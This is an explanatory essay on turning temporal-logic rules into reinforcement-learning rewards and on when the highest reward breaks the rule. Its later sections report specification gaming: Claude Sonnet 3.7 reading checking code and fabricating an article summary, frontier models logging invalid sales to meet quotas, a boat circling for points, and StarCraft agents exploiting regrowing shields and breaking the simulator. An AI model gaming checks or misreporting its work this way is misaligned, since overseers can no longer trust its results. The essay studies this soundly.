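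A robot that stays inside the funnel at every step keeps the rule. But the algorithm maximizes the sum of the rewards, and a high sum doesn't ensure that every reward is positive. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee. In one experiment, a robot had to stay within 1 unit of a point for 200 seconds. After almost the same training time, the funnel reward produced a robustness of 0.938 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.102 for an earlier method. The robot kept the rule under both methods, so the funnel reward improved only the margin.

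In another experiment, a robot that had to visit two regions at set times failed when the researchers removed $m(t)$ from the reward. This is surprising because $m(t)$ depends only on time, so in episodes of fixed length it changes every policy's return by the same amount and can't change which policy is best. Any benefit must have come from how the learning algorithm responded to the rewards. However, the funnel can affect the ranking of policies when two rules are active at once, because the paper then uses the lower of their rewards.

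Mistakes in the formula are a more basic risk. As printed, Saxena and colleagues' margin for a pendulum is $0.05 - \min(|\theta|, |\omega|)$, where $\theta$ is its angle from upright and $\omega$ its speed of rotation. The rule requires both to be small, so the minimum should be a maximum. With the minimum, a pendulum hanging motionless would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues' toaster formula has a similar mistake, which would let the arm hit the table as long as it stayed away from the toaster. Both are presumably misprints, since the systems learned their tasks. Software that derives the reward from the rule would avoid such mistakes.

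Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replace the funnel with a tube, a region of space that moves and changes size over time. A separate program first computes a tube such that every path inside it keeps the rule. If the tube is a ball with centre $c(t)$ and radius $R(t)$, the reward is

$$r_t = k\,\big(R(t) - \lVert x_t - c(t) \rVert\big),$$

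which is positive inside the tube and highest at its centre. Here $x_t$ is the system's state and $k$ is a positive constant.

Staying inside the tube again guarantees that the system keeps the rule, but maximizing the summed reward does not. If the system can follow the tube's centre exactly, the best policy does so and keeps the rule. If its motors are too weak for that, the best policy may leave the tube for a while to earn more reward later. The tube also commits the system to one way of keeping the rule. If the rule lets a spacecraft pass through either of two separate regions, the tube leads through only one, and the reward penalizes the other route.

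In one test, a cart had to swing a pole upright within 5 seconds, then stay between positions 4 and 5 from 10 to 12 seconds and between −4 and −3 from 18 to 20 seconds. Computing the tube took about 25 seconds, and training took about 15 minutes. Jagabathula and colleagues report that the policy satisfied the rule, but the cart slipped slightly outside the tube between 10 and 12 seconds. They present its recovery as an advantage over controllers that fail completely after such an error. They acknowledge that even a brief exit could cause a collision in a safety-critical setting, and they leave firm guarantees to future work.

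### Guidance that cancels out

All of these methods change what the system is trying to maximize. Potential-based shaping adds frequent rewards without doing so. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that says how promising each state is, and adds the following to the original reward at every step:

$$\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Adalat and Belardinelli credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with the proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted total of the added rewards is

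$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big)
&= \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big)\\
&= \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).
\end{aligned}
$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The final term is zero if the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. In an endless run, it tends to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the policy can't affect. Every policy's expected return from $s_0$ shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

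For example, suppose the potential is minus the distance to a goal, with no discounting. A robot that moves from 3 metres away to 2, 1 and 0 earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 in shaping rewards. If it moves to 2 metres, back to 3, and then to 2, 1 and 0, it earns 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. It gains nothing from the detour, whereas the boat gained reward by circling to hit the same green blocks.

### Potentials from ordered requirements

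Berducci and colleagues construct such a potential automatically. Their method, hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS), sorts requirements into safety, a single target and comfort, in that order of importance. For a model racing car, safety means never hitting a wall and the target is to complete a lap. The five comfort requirements include smooth steering and keeping within a speed range.

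Each requirement $\varphi$ gets a score $r(\varphi, s)$ between 0 and 1. Safety scores are either 0 or 1, while the others fall gradually from 1 as the violation grows. The potential is

$$\Psi(s) = \sum_{\varphi} r(\varphi, s) \prod_{\varphi' \text{ above } \varphi} r(\varphi', s),$$

so the scores of all more important requirements multiply each score. A car that is halfway round the track and fully comfortable has a potential of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 5 × 0.5 for comfort, or 4 in total. If it hits a wall, the potential drops to 0. Comfort also counts for more as the car approaches the finish.

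Berducci and colleagues tested the trained policies with yes-or-no checks that were not used in the rewards. The table shows how often each policy both stayed safe and reached its target.

| Task | End-of-episode robustness | Sliding-window robustness | Hand-made reward | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 32% | 0% | 74% | 73% |
| Following another car | 12% | 0% | 97% | 99% |
| Lunar lander | 0% | 49% | 72% | 91% |
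| Two-legged robot, flat ground | 45% | 0% | 99% | 96% |
| Two-legged robot, rough ground | 0% | 0% | 29% | 85% |

HPRS roughly matched the hand-made rewards on three tasks and clearly beat them on the other two. A plain weighted sum of the requirements did as well as HPRS on the lap and lander tasks but reached only 3% on rough ground.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Shaping preserves the best policy of the original reward, whether or not that reward captures the rule. In HPRS, the original reward is 1 when the target holds and 0 otherwise. Safety affects this reward only because a violation ends the episode. Suppose one policy completes the lap 80% of the time and crashes the other 20%, while another completes it 79% of the time and never crashes. Without discounting, the first policy scores higher under the original reward and any correctly shaped version of it, even though the designers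 ranked safety above the target.

The original reward doesn't include comfort, so a smooth lap and a jerky one earn the same. Yet adding the comfort requirements to the potential changed how the racing car drove. The share of time with smooth control rose from 32% to 70%, and the share of time above the minimum speed fell from 89% to 48%. If the theorem applied exactly, the extra terms could have affected the course of learning but not which policies were best.

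The theorem probably didn't apply exactly to the system that Berducci and colleagues trained. They state it for rewards without discounting and add $\Psi(s_{t+1}) - \Psi(s_t)$ at each step, but they trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so the potentials no longer cancel. Each state along the way contributes 1% of its potential, discounted like any other reward, which means the system does earn something for comfort. Their definition also doesn't set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. The final potential can be as high as 7 for the racing car, while completing the lap earns only 1. These departures from the theorem may well have improved the driving.

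A designer could base the original reward only on the rule, giving 1 at the end of a trace that keeps it and 0 otherwise. Robustness would be only the potential, calculated from a state that includes any memory the rule needs. With no discounting and a final potential of zero, the best policy would be the one most likely to keep the rule, even if robustness ranked violations badly. But a learning algorithm may stop well short of the best policy, and a misleading potential can still affect which policy it learns.

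## Where the highest reward breaks the rule

Even if a learning algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward, that policy can break the rule. Designers usually want the policy most likely to keep the rule, but they may train for the highest expected robustness or the highest expected discounted reward instead. Each of these three goals can favor a different policy.

### Probability, margin and reward

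Suppose policy A keeps a rule by a margin of 1 in 90% of its runs and breaks it by 1 in the other 10%. Policy B always keeps the rule by a margin of 0.2. A's expected robustness is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and B's is 0.2. A system that maximizes expected robustness therefore chooses A, even though only B always keeps the rule.

A low enough cap on the margin reverses this ranking, but the score still doesn't track the probability, even if the cap is zero and only the violations count. With a cap of zero, Policy A averages −0.1 and ranks below a policy that breaks the rule by 0.01 in every run, which averages −0.01.

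*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) treats probability and expected robustness as separate goals and argues for robustness. If no policy can keep the rule, every policy has zero probability of keeping it, but expected robustness still favors the one that comes closest. The paper also proves that, for certain systems and "eventually" rules, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest probability of keeping the rule. In two simulated navigation tasks, training for robustness did better on both measures than training for probability. Policies A and B show that maximizing expected robustness doesn't always maximize the probability of keeping the rule, but a graded goal may still be easier to learn from when training is short.

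A compromise is to maximize the probability that the margin reaches a chosen threshold. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for margins in time. The choice of threshold can change which policy wins. Between policies A and B, a threshold of 0.2 favors B, which has a 100% chance of reaching it, compared with 90% for A. A threshold of 0.5 favors A, which still has a 90% chance, while B has none.

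However, standard learning algorithms need a sum of rewards. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) points out that neither the probability of keeping a rule nor its expected robustness has that form, because both depend on the complete trace. Both papers therefore optimize an approximation. For the rule "eventually $\varphi$", Wang and colleagues add $e^\beta$ for each moment when $\varphi$ holds with the required margin and 1 for every other moment. They state that the best policy for this sum approaches the best policy for the original goal as $\beta$ grows.

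That doesn't follow. If $\varphi$ holds with the required margin at $N$ of a run's $M$ moments, the sum is

$$N e^\beta + (M - N) = M + N(e^\beta - 1).$$

For every positive $\beta$, the best policy is therefore the one with the highest expected $N$. Suppose one policy meets the condition at exactly one moment in every run. Another has a 50% chance of meeting it at ten moments and otherwise never meets it. The second policy scores higher because its expected $N$ is 5 rather than 1, even though it breaks the rule half the time. The approximation is harmless only when meeting the condition for longer doesn't require meeting it less reliably.

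Discounting has a similar effect when runs can end early. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that, on finite traces, if a system receives a reward of 1 at the end of each run that keeps the rule, its expected reward equals the probability of keeping the rule. If all runs have the same length, discounting multiplies every policy's value by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But if a run ends as soon as the system reaches its goal, a discount factor of 0.99 ranks a policy that succeeds 80% of the time after 10 steps (worth 0.72) above one that succeeds 90% of the time after 50 steps (worth 0.54).

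### Two ways to obey, one reward

Many rules have no natural end, such as a rule that a patrol robot must keep returning to each room. Computer scientists call a rule about endless runs ω-regular (omega-regular) if a finite automaton can check it. This class includes every rule that can be written in linear temporal logic.

In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed a way to turn such rules into rewards. They used a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of "good" and "bad" sets of transitions. A run keeps the rule if, for at least one pair, good transitions occur infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. The designer picks a pair and gives a positive reward for its good transitions, a penalty for its bad ones and zero for the rest. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy keeps the rule with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every policy with the highest reward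 does too, given a high enough discount factor and a large enough penalty.

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) refuted this claim with the example of a robot on a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in one corner. It must eventually settle permanently in one of the two neighboring cells, and it must never enter the cell diagonally opposite the start. At each step it can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in its row with probability $p$ and to the other cell in its column with probability $1-p$.

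The robot is certain to keep this rule if it goes once and then rests wherever it lands. But the rule allows two resting places, so the automaton has two pairs, and each pair rewards resting in only one of those places. Suppose $p = 1/2$ and the designer picks the pair for the neighbor in the same row.

1. From the start, the robot has a 1/2 chance of reaching the rewarded cell, where it rests and collects reward for ever.
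2. Otherwise it lands in the other neighboring cell. Resting there would keep the rule but never earn a positive reward, so the best policy moves on.
3. From that cell, the robot has a 1/2 chance of entering the forbidden cell and a 1/2 chance of returning to the start.

If $V$ is the probability that the robot ends up in the rewarded cell, then $V = \frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac12 V$, so $V = 2/3$. The policy with the highest reward therefore breaks the rule in a third of its runs. For other values of $p$, the probability of success is $1/(2-p)$ with one pair and $1/(1+p)$ with the other, and both are below 1 whenever $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1. The reward commits the robot to one way of keeping the rule, just as the tube leads a spacecraft through only one of two permitted regions.

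The second counterexample from Hahn and colleagues has only one pair and no bad transitions. The robot must never enter a blue cell and must visit green cells infinitely often. One action is certain to satisfy this rule, and another satisfies it with probability $p$. When $p$ is above 1/2, the policy with the highest reward chooses the risky action, evidently because it brings rewards more often when it succeeds.

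Two simpler policies illustrate the underlying problem. The first always makes a good transition every ten steps. The second has a 0.5 probability of making one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never making any. At 1 point per good transition, their expected long-run averages are 0.1 and 0.5 points per step. Yet the first policy always keeps the rule, while the second breaks it with probability 0.5.

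Their solution makes the frequency of good transitions irrelevant. After each good transition, the run jumps to a new final state with a small probability $1-\zeta$, and the system maximizes the probability of reaching that state. A run with infinitely many good transitions reaches it with probability 1, however rare those transitions are, while a run with only $k$ of them reaches it with probability $1-\zeta^k$, close to zero if $\zeta$ is close enough to 1. They also replace the Rabin automaton with one that lets the policy choose how to keep an "or" rule.

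How close $\zeta$ must be to 1 depends on the task. With 20 good transitions on a path that ultimately breaks the rule, the probability of reaching the final state is 88% for $\zeta = 0.9$ and 18% for $\zeta = 0.99$. In one experiment, a misleading path of this kind competed with a path that kept the rule. The theory guaranteed the right choice for any $\zeta$, but at low values the learning algorithm rated the two paths as equally good.

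### The dangling wire

Reward machines can fail in the same way, even though their internal memory lets them follow complicated rules. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) describes a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office and earns a reward for each completed round. An electrical wire hangs across the path between rooms A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by taking the long way to B and then retracing its steps. It can also try to repair the wire. A successful repair opens a shorter loop, but the attempt has a 1/5 chance of permanently disabling the robot.

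Suppose, for illustration, that a safe round takes 20 steps and a short one 12, that the robot earns 1 point per round, and that it attempts any repair at the very start. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the two plans are worth

$$V_{\text{safe}} = \gamma^{20} + \gamma^{40} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma^{20}}, \qquad V_{\text{risky}} = 0.8\cdot\frac{\gamma^{12}}{1-\gamma^{12}}.$$

| Discount factor | Safe plan | Risky plan | Penalty for a failed repair that would make the plans equal |
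|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 4.49 | 6.24 | 8.75 |
| 0.999 | 49.5 | 66.2 | 84 |

The risky plan still ranks higher with less discounting. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the ratio of its value to the safe plan's approaches 0.8 × 20/12, so it stays a third better. If the short round took more than 16 steps, a discount factor close enough to 1 would make the safe plan better. Whether the robot takes the risky plan therefore depends on the floor plan, which is unrelated to how much the designer minds losing the robot.

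A penalty for failed repairs could fix the problem, but its size would have to grow with the discount factor. A penalty of 10 is enough at 0.99 but far too small at 0.999. The designer would also need to know the probability of failure, which a learning system usually has to discover by trying.

### Putting the rule first

Hahn and colleagues solve this with an ω-regular reward machine, which adds a rule to the ordinary reward machine. The designer marks one of the machine's states as accepting, here the state reached by completing a round. A policy must first maximize the probability of visiting that state infinitely often, and discounted reward only decides among the policies that achieve that maximum. The safe plan keeps the robot patrolling forever with probability 1 and the risky plan with probability 0.8, so the safe plan ranks higher however long the rounds are. In their experiment,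 the robot learned to patrol without going near the wire.

Standard learning algorithms need a single number, so the paper splits each run into two phases. In the first phase, the robot collects its ordinary rewards. At each step it has a probability of $1-\lambda$ of moving to the second phase, where $\lambda$ is the discount factor. The chance of still being in the first phase after $t$ steps is $\lambda^t$, which has the same effect as discounting. (The paper's formal definition swaps the two probabilities, presumably by mistake, but its diagram has them the right way round.) In the second phase, the robot earns nothing until it reaches a final state like the one in the 2018 method, which pays a large reward $f$. A policy's total value is then approximately

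$$\text{discounted reward} + f \times \text{probability of keeping the rule}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and $f = 10$, the default in the paper's experiments, the safe plan is worth 4.49 + 10 = 14.49, slightly more than the risky plan's 6.24 + 8 = 14.24. With a discount factor of 0.999, $f$ would have to exceed 84, just like the penalty in the table. The paper proves that a large enough $f$ always exists, but its size depends on probabilities that the designer doesn't know. If $f$ is too small, the method goes back to trading the rule against the reward without warning.

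A system can also earn more by delaying what the rule requires. Suppose it can choose A or B at every step. A earns 1 point and B earns nothing, but the rule requires the system to choose B infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.99, choosing A forever earns 100 points and breaks the rule. Choosing A for 1,000 steps and B from then on earns 99.996 points and keeps the rule. The system could always earn slightly more by switching to B later, so Hahn and colleagues conclude that a best policy may not exist and that the designer has to accept one that comes close.

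This weakens one of their suggestions. For the boat that circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing its race, they propose rewarding the boat for hitting targets only if it eventually finishes. But a boat that circles for hours before finishing meets that condition, and it earns almost as much reward as one that circles for ever. Requiring the boat to finish by a deadline would prevent this.

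### Why no discount factor is always safe

All these methods require some number to be large enough, and researchers have asked whether a better design could avoid this requirement. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define an optimality-preserving translation as a procedure that turns a rule into a reward without knowing the environment's probabilities. Every policy that is best for the reward must also be best for the rule, whatever those probabilities are.

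No such translation into discounted reward exists, even for the simple rule "eventually reach the goal". The proof uses a system that must choose between door 1, which leads straight to the goal, and door 2, which leads to a waiting room.

1. Suppose at first that door 1 always works and nobody ever leaves the waiting room. A correct reward must then give door 1 a higher value than door 2, by some amount $\varepsilon$.
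2. Now suppose that the system has a tiny chance of moving from the waiting room to the goal at each step. If the chance is small enough, the move almost always comes so late that discounting makes it nearly worthless, and the value of door 2 barely changes.
3. Suppose also that door 1 has a tiny chance of leading to a dead end. Its value barely changes either, so it is still higher than that of door 2.
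4. But door 2 now leads to the goal with probability 1, and door 1 does not. The policy with the highest reward is wrong.

For example, suppose door 1 works 90% of the time, the chance of leaving the waiting room is 0.001 per step, and the system earns 1 point for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, door 1 is worth 0.90 and door 2 only 0.09. Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 makes door 2 worth 0.91, slightly more than door 1. But if the chance of leaving is 0.0001 per step, door 2's value falls to 0.50. For any discount factor, door 1 is worth more than door 2 if the chance of leaving is low enough.

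The proof also covers rewards that depend on the entire history, so more memory doesn't help. A small change extends the proof to safety rules. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026), no translation can preserve even near-optimality.

This is compatible with published methods that do have guarantees. For any given environment, a high enough discount factor works, but no single discount factor works for all environments. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that the designers of one earlier algorithm chose the discount factor using assumptions about the unknown environment. Such a guarantee is useful if an engineer can defend those assumptions, for instance because the system can't take more than an hour to reach its goal. Alur and colleagues observe that, in practice, people using the 2018 method set the parameter to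 a large default value.

### Average reward

Averaging the reward over an endless run removes the effect of delay. Suppose a system earns 1 point at every step after it has reached its goal and nothing before. Its long-run average is 1 if it ever gets there and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching the goal. Door 2 now scores 1 and door 1 scores 0.9. Alur and colleagues use this reward to translate "eventually" rules in a way that preserves optimality, and they use its mirror image for safety rules. The disadvantage is that a system scores the same whether it arrives after ten steps or ten million.

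Average reward has trouble with "infinitely often", though. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that sees only labels such as "green" works for this rule in every environment. Such a machine has to give a higher score to a run that is always green than to one that never is. A run that is green once every million steps keeps the rule, but it must then score almost the same as one that is never green. An action that leads to permanent green with probability 0.99 can therefore score higher than one that is certain to lead to rare green. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine with more information could do better.

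*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that, for every ω-regular rule, a reward machine can be built so that the highest reward doesn't come from breaking the rule. The machine takes the system's actual states and actions as input and records every transition that has occurred. It uses this record to identify groups of states in which the system could stay for ever while keeping the rule, and it assigns one action to each state in a group. It then gives 1 point per step as long as the system stays in the group and takes the assigned actions. If the rule is to keep seeing green for ever, a system that sees it once in a million steps gets as much reward as one that sees it all the time.

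The machine's memory is essential. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that never goes there and a car that goes once can spend the rest of an endless run in the same way. Any reward without memory therefore gives both cars the same average, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. However, the general machine can be exponentially large, and the proof assumes that the system has finitely many states and can observe them fully.

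*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) avoids the record of past transitions by covering fewer cases. Its main result requires that the system can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent damage like that of the patrol robot. It must also still be possible to keep the rule after any finite stretch of bad behavior. "Keep returning to every room" qualifies, but "always stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians" does not, because coming too close once breaks it for good.

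Their method also needs a large enough penalty for resetting the automaton that follows the rule. The system may reset the automaton because it can get stuck, but the penalty must ensure that resetting forever is never worthwhile. If policies that keep resetting do so at least once every 1,000 steps on average, the proof requires a penalty of more than 1,000 points, but the designer generally doesn't know this frequency.

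When Kazemi and colleagues add a second reward with lower priority than the rule, the system again has an incentive to delay. In their example, it earns points in one state but must visit another infinitely often. If it spends $k$ steps in the first state between visits, it averages $k/(k+2)$ points per step, so a larger $k$ is always better. The best policy keeps lengthening the gaps between visits forever, which takes unlimited memory.

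### When to stop training

Even with a correct translation, the designer doesn't know how long to train. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solves a series of discounted problems, with a discount factor of $1-1/k$ in round $k$. With probability 1, every policy it produces from some round onwards is the best one, but nobody can tell when that round has come. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* criticizes the proof for giving no insight into when this happens.

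Alur and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for safety rules. Without some knowledge of the environment's probabilities, no algorithm can set a limit in advance on how many trials it needs to find a nearly best policy. Suppose a system has to choose between two pumps, and the rule is that the pump must never fail. One pump never fails, and the other fails once in a million uses. In an endless run, the second pump is certain to fail eventually, so choosing it reduces the probability of keeping the rule from 1 to 0. But an engineer who tests each pump 1,000 times has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures.

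The loss is this large only when the run is endless. If the system uses its pump only 1,000 times, the wrong choice lowers the probability of keeping the rule by 0.1 percentage points. A fixed time limit makes the rule easier to learn and lets a designer use a reward at the end of the run that equals the probability of keeping the rule.

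## What counts as gaming a graded rule

The patrol robot that tries to repair the dangling wire follows the plan with the highest expected reward, and it breaks its rule in a fifth of its runs. Whether it is gaming the reward depends on what its designer wanted, which isn't specified in the reward formula.

Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts did not expect, is at one end. The robot that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it is at the other. They add that there is no objective way to tell the two types of solution apart. Surprise does not distinguish them, because nobody foresaw either behavior. The difference is in how the designers viewed the result. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, and the move helped it do so.

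*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provisionally defines specification gaming as an action that the developers or users did not intend and that scores highly. But a graded rule gives almost every behavior some score, so "highly" needs a point of comparison. We can say that a policy games a score if the designer, knowing all the facts, would prefer another policy that the system could have learned, and training did not produce that other policy because it scores worse.

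The boat that circled instead of finishing its race fits this definition well. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the reward was the score in the game CoastRunners, which gives no points directly for progress around the course. The boat circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and training favored this over finishing the race because it scored better. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

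### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this comparison into mathematics. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two rewards. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

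Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one return and lowers the other. A tie under either reward doesn't count.

In their main example, a robot cleans some of the three rooms in a house. Its owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, but the robot earns 1 point for each. This pair of reward functions is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more to the owner than any single room. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the pair becomes hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the first two rooms than for cleaning only the third, even though the owner values the first two at 2.5 in total.

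The same arithmetic applies to a score that counts violations. Suppose a car can break three rules, and the designer puts the harm of breaking them at 1, 1.5 and 2. If each policy breaks the same rules on every run, a lower count always means less harm. That can fail when a policy breaks a rule on only some runs. Policy A always breaks the third rule, so it averages 1 violation and a harm of 2. Policy B always breaks the first rule and also breaks the second in 20% of its runs, so it averages 1.2 violations and a harm of 1.3. A scores better on the count, although B does less harm on average.

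### When a pair can't be hacked

Two rewards are obviously unhackable on a set of policies if they are equivalent (they rank the policies in the same order) or if one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same return). Skalse and colleagues prove that these are often the only cases. There are no others if the set of policies contains an open set.

If a policy is in an open set, so is every policy with only slightly different action probabilities. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, an environment in which every state is reachable, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the highest, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem.

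The proof rests on the fact that returns are linear:

1. A policy's return is $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$, where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. In the space of these visit counts, each reward is a direction, and the return rises steadily along it.
2. Leave out any part of the two rewards that no change of policy can affect, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be their directions, as vectors of length 1. If the rewards rank policies differently, there is an angle $\theta > 0$ between them.
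3. Now change the visit counts slightly in the direction $u_1 - u_2$. The first return rises in proportion to $u_1 \cdot (u_1 - u_2) = 1 - \cos\theta$. The second changes in proportion to $u_2 \cdot (u_1 - u_2) = \cos\theta - 1$, which is negative.
4. An open set allows small changes in every direction, including this one, so the pair is hackable.

Potential-based shaping passes the test because its effect on returns drops out in step 2.

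For a graded rule, one reward is the score and the other is the designer's true view of the violations. Under the theorem, preventing gaming requires the two to agree on how much worse one violation is than another, as well as on which is worse. Suppose the score is the excess over a speed limit, while the designer thinks harm grows with the square of the excess. Both rank any two speeds in the same order. A policy that always exceeds the limit by 10 km/h has an average excess of 10 and an average squared excess of 100. A policy that exceeds it by 20 km/h in 40% of its runs, and otherwise complies, averages 8 and 160. The second policy has the better score, but the designer prefers the first. A designer who has only ranked the violations hasn't decided how much worse each one is.

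Robustness is a score for a whole trace, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition on rewards. However, Skalse and colleagues give a simpler argument for systems that can choose at random between two policies at the start of a run. This argument also applies to scores for whole traces because it requires only that averages be linear in the probability of each choice.

A finite set of policies allows more pairs of rewards to be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues state that for any reward and any finite set of policies, there is another non-trivial reward that is not equivalent to the first and is unhackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line. Two non-trivial rewards can only rank two policies the same way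 or in opposite ways, so the rewards are either equivalent or hackable. The corrected theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists, not that the designer's score is one.

### The argument against grading

The claim that grading invites gaming needs three premises:

1. The score ranks some behaviors differently from the designer.
2. The system can carry out those behaviors.
3. Training pushes the system hard enough to find them.

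The theorem makes the first premise almost certain for a graded score. But it also applies to yes-or-no rewards, which are proxies too unless the designer considers all violations equally bad. Suppose one policy passes pedestrians 1 centimetre too close in 20% of its runs, and another hits a pedestrian in 10%. A yes-or-no reward gives the second policy a higher average score because it breaks the rule less often.

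AI systems do game pass-or-fail tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested language models in eight settings. In one, the model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. The automatic check required only an answer in the correct format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and then made up a summary of an article it had never seen. In another setting, the model could reach its sales quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as one made by a colleague. Every frontier model they tested gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the eight settings.

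Using a yes-or-no verdict instead of a graded violation score doesn't prevent gaming, and in one respect the graded score is no worse. If some policy always keeps the rule, and the score is zero only for compliant traces, then both have the same best policies. These are the policies that keep the rule with probability 1, which gives them an expected violation of zero and the highest yes-or-no reward.

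Grading gives credit for behavior that falls short of the goal, and a system can earn that credit without reaching the goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Because success is so rare, researchers commonly use the game's score as the reward, and the score also rises when the player kills monsters or collects gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring systems stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Rewarding only success would have prevented this, but those systems would probably have learned nothing.

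### Harmless disagreements

Another objection to the first premise is that many differences in ranking don't matter. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and they warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a tiny difference the same as a catastrophic one. It also counts behavior that scores badly but would please the designer, which a system is unlikely to find by maximizing the score.

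*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a less demanding definition. Under it, a score is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives normally. The cars optimized for average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left other drivers stuck. The true reward, which is minus the total commute time, fell from about −2,300 to −57,000.

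This definition suits cases where the designer already has an acceptable policy to fall back on. It works less well for judging a rule score on its own, because it doesn't count gaming that still leaves the system better than the base policy. If a car learns to brake earlier for pedestrians but also to speed past schools when nobody is on the road, its overall improvement could hide the speeding.

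### Whether the system can reach the gap

A difference in ranking is harmless if the system can't exploit it, and whether it can depends on the environment as much as on the formula. Dharna and colleagues point out that the boat would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been laid out differently or the course had had no lagoon. They give a similar example from the battle game StarCraft II, where researchers rewarded teams of agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields. When the enemies were Protoss, a race whose shields regrow, the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. They couldn't have repeated this against enemies that don't recover.

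A designer can therefore sometimes fix the environment or limit the system's options. A planner that chooses from a short list of maneuvers is the easiest case, because an engineer can compare the score's ranking of the list with their own. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable, but the proof compares only two policies. Nobody can list the options in advance for a system that learns its own behavior. When the StarCraft researchers closed the shield loophole, their agents found a way to break the simulator.

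### How hard training pushes

The third premise can fail because training often stops well short of the highest score. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often harder optimization of a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They used small artificial environments, such as grid worlds, and created proxies by blending the true reward with a second random one. The true reward dropped in only 19.3% of their experiments. Engineers don't write scores by random blending, so this percentage is a poor guide to rule scores in practice, but it does refute the idea that a wrong score always ends in gaming.

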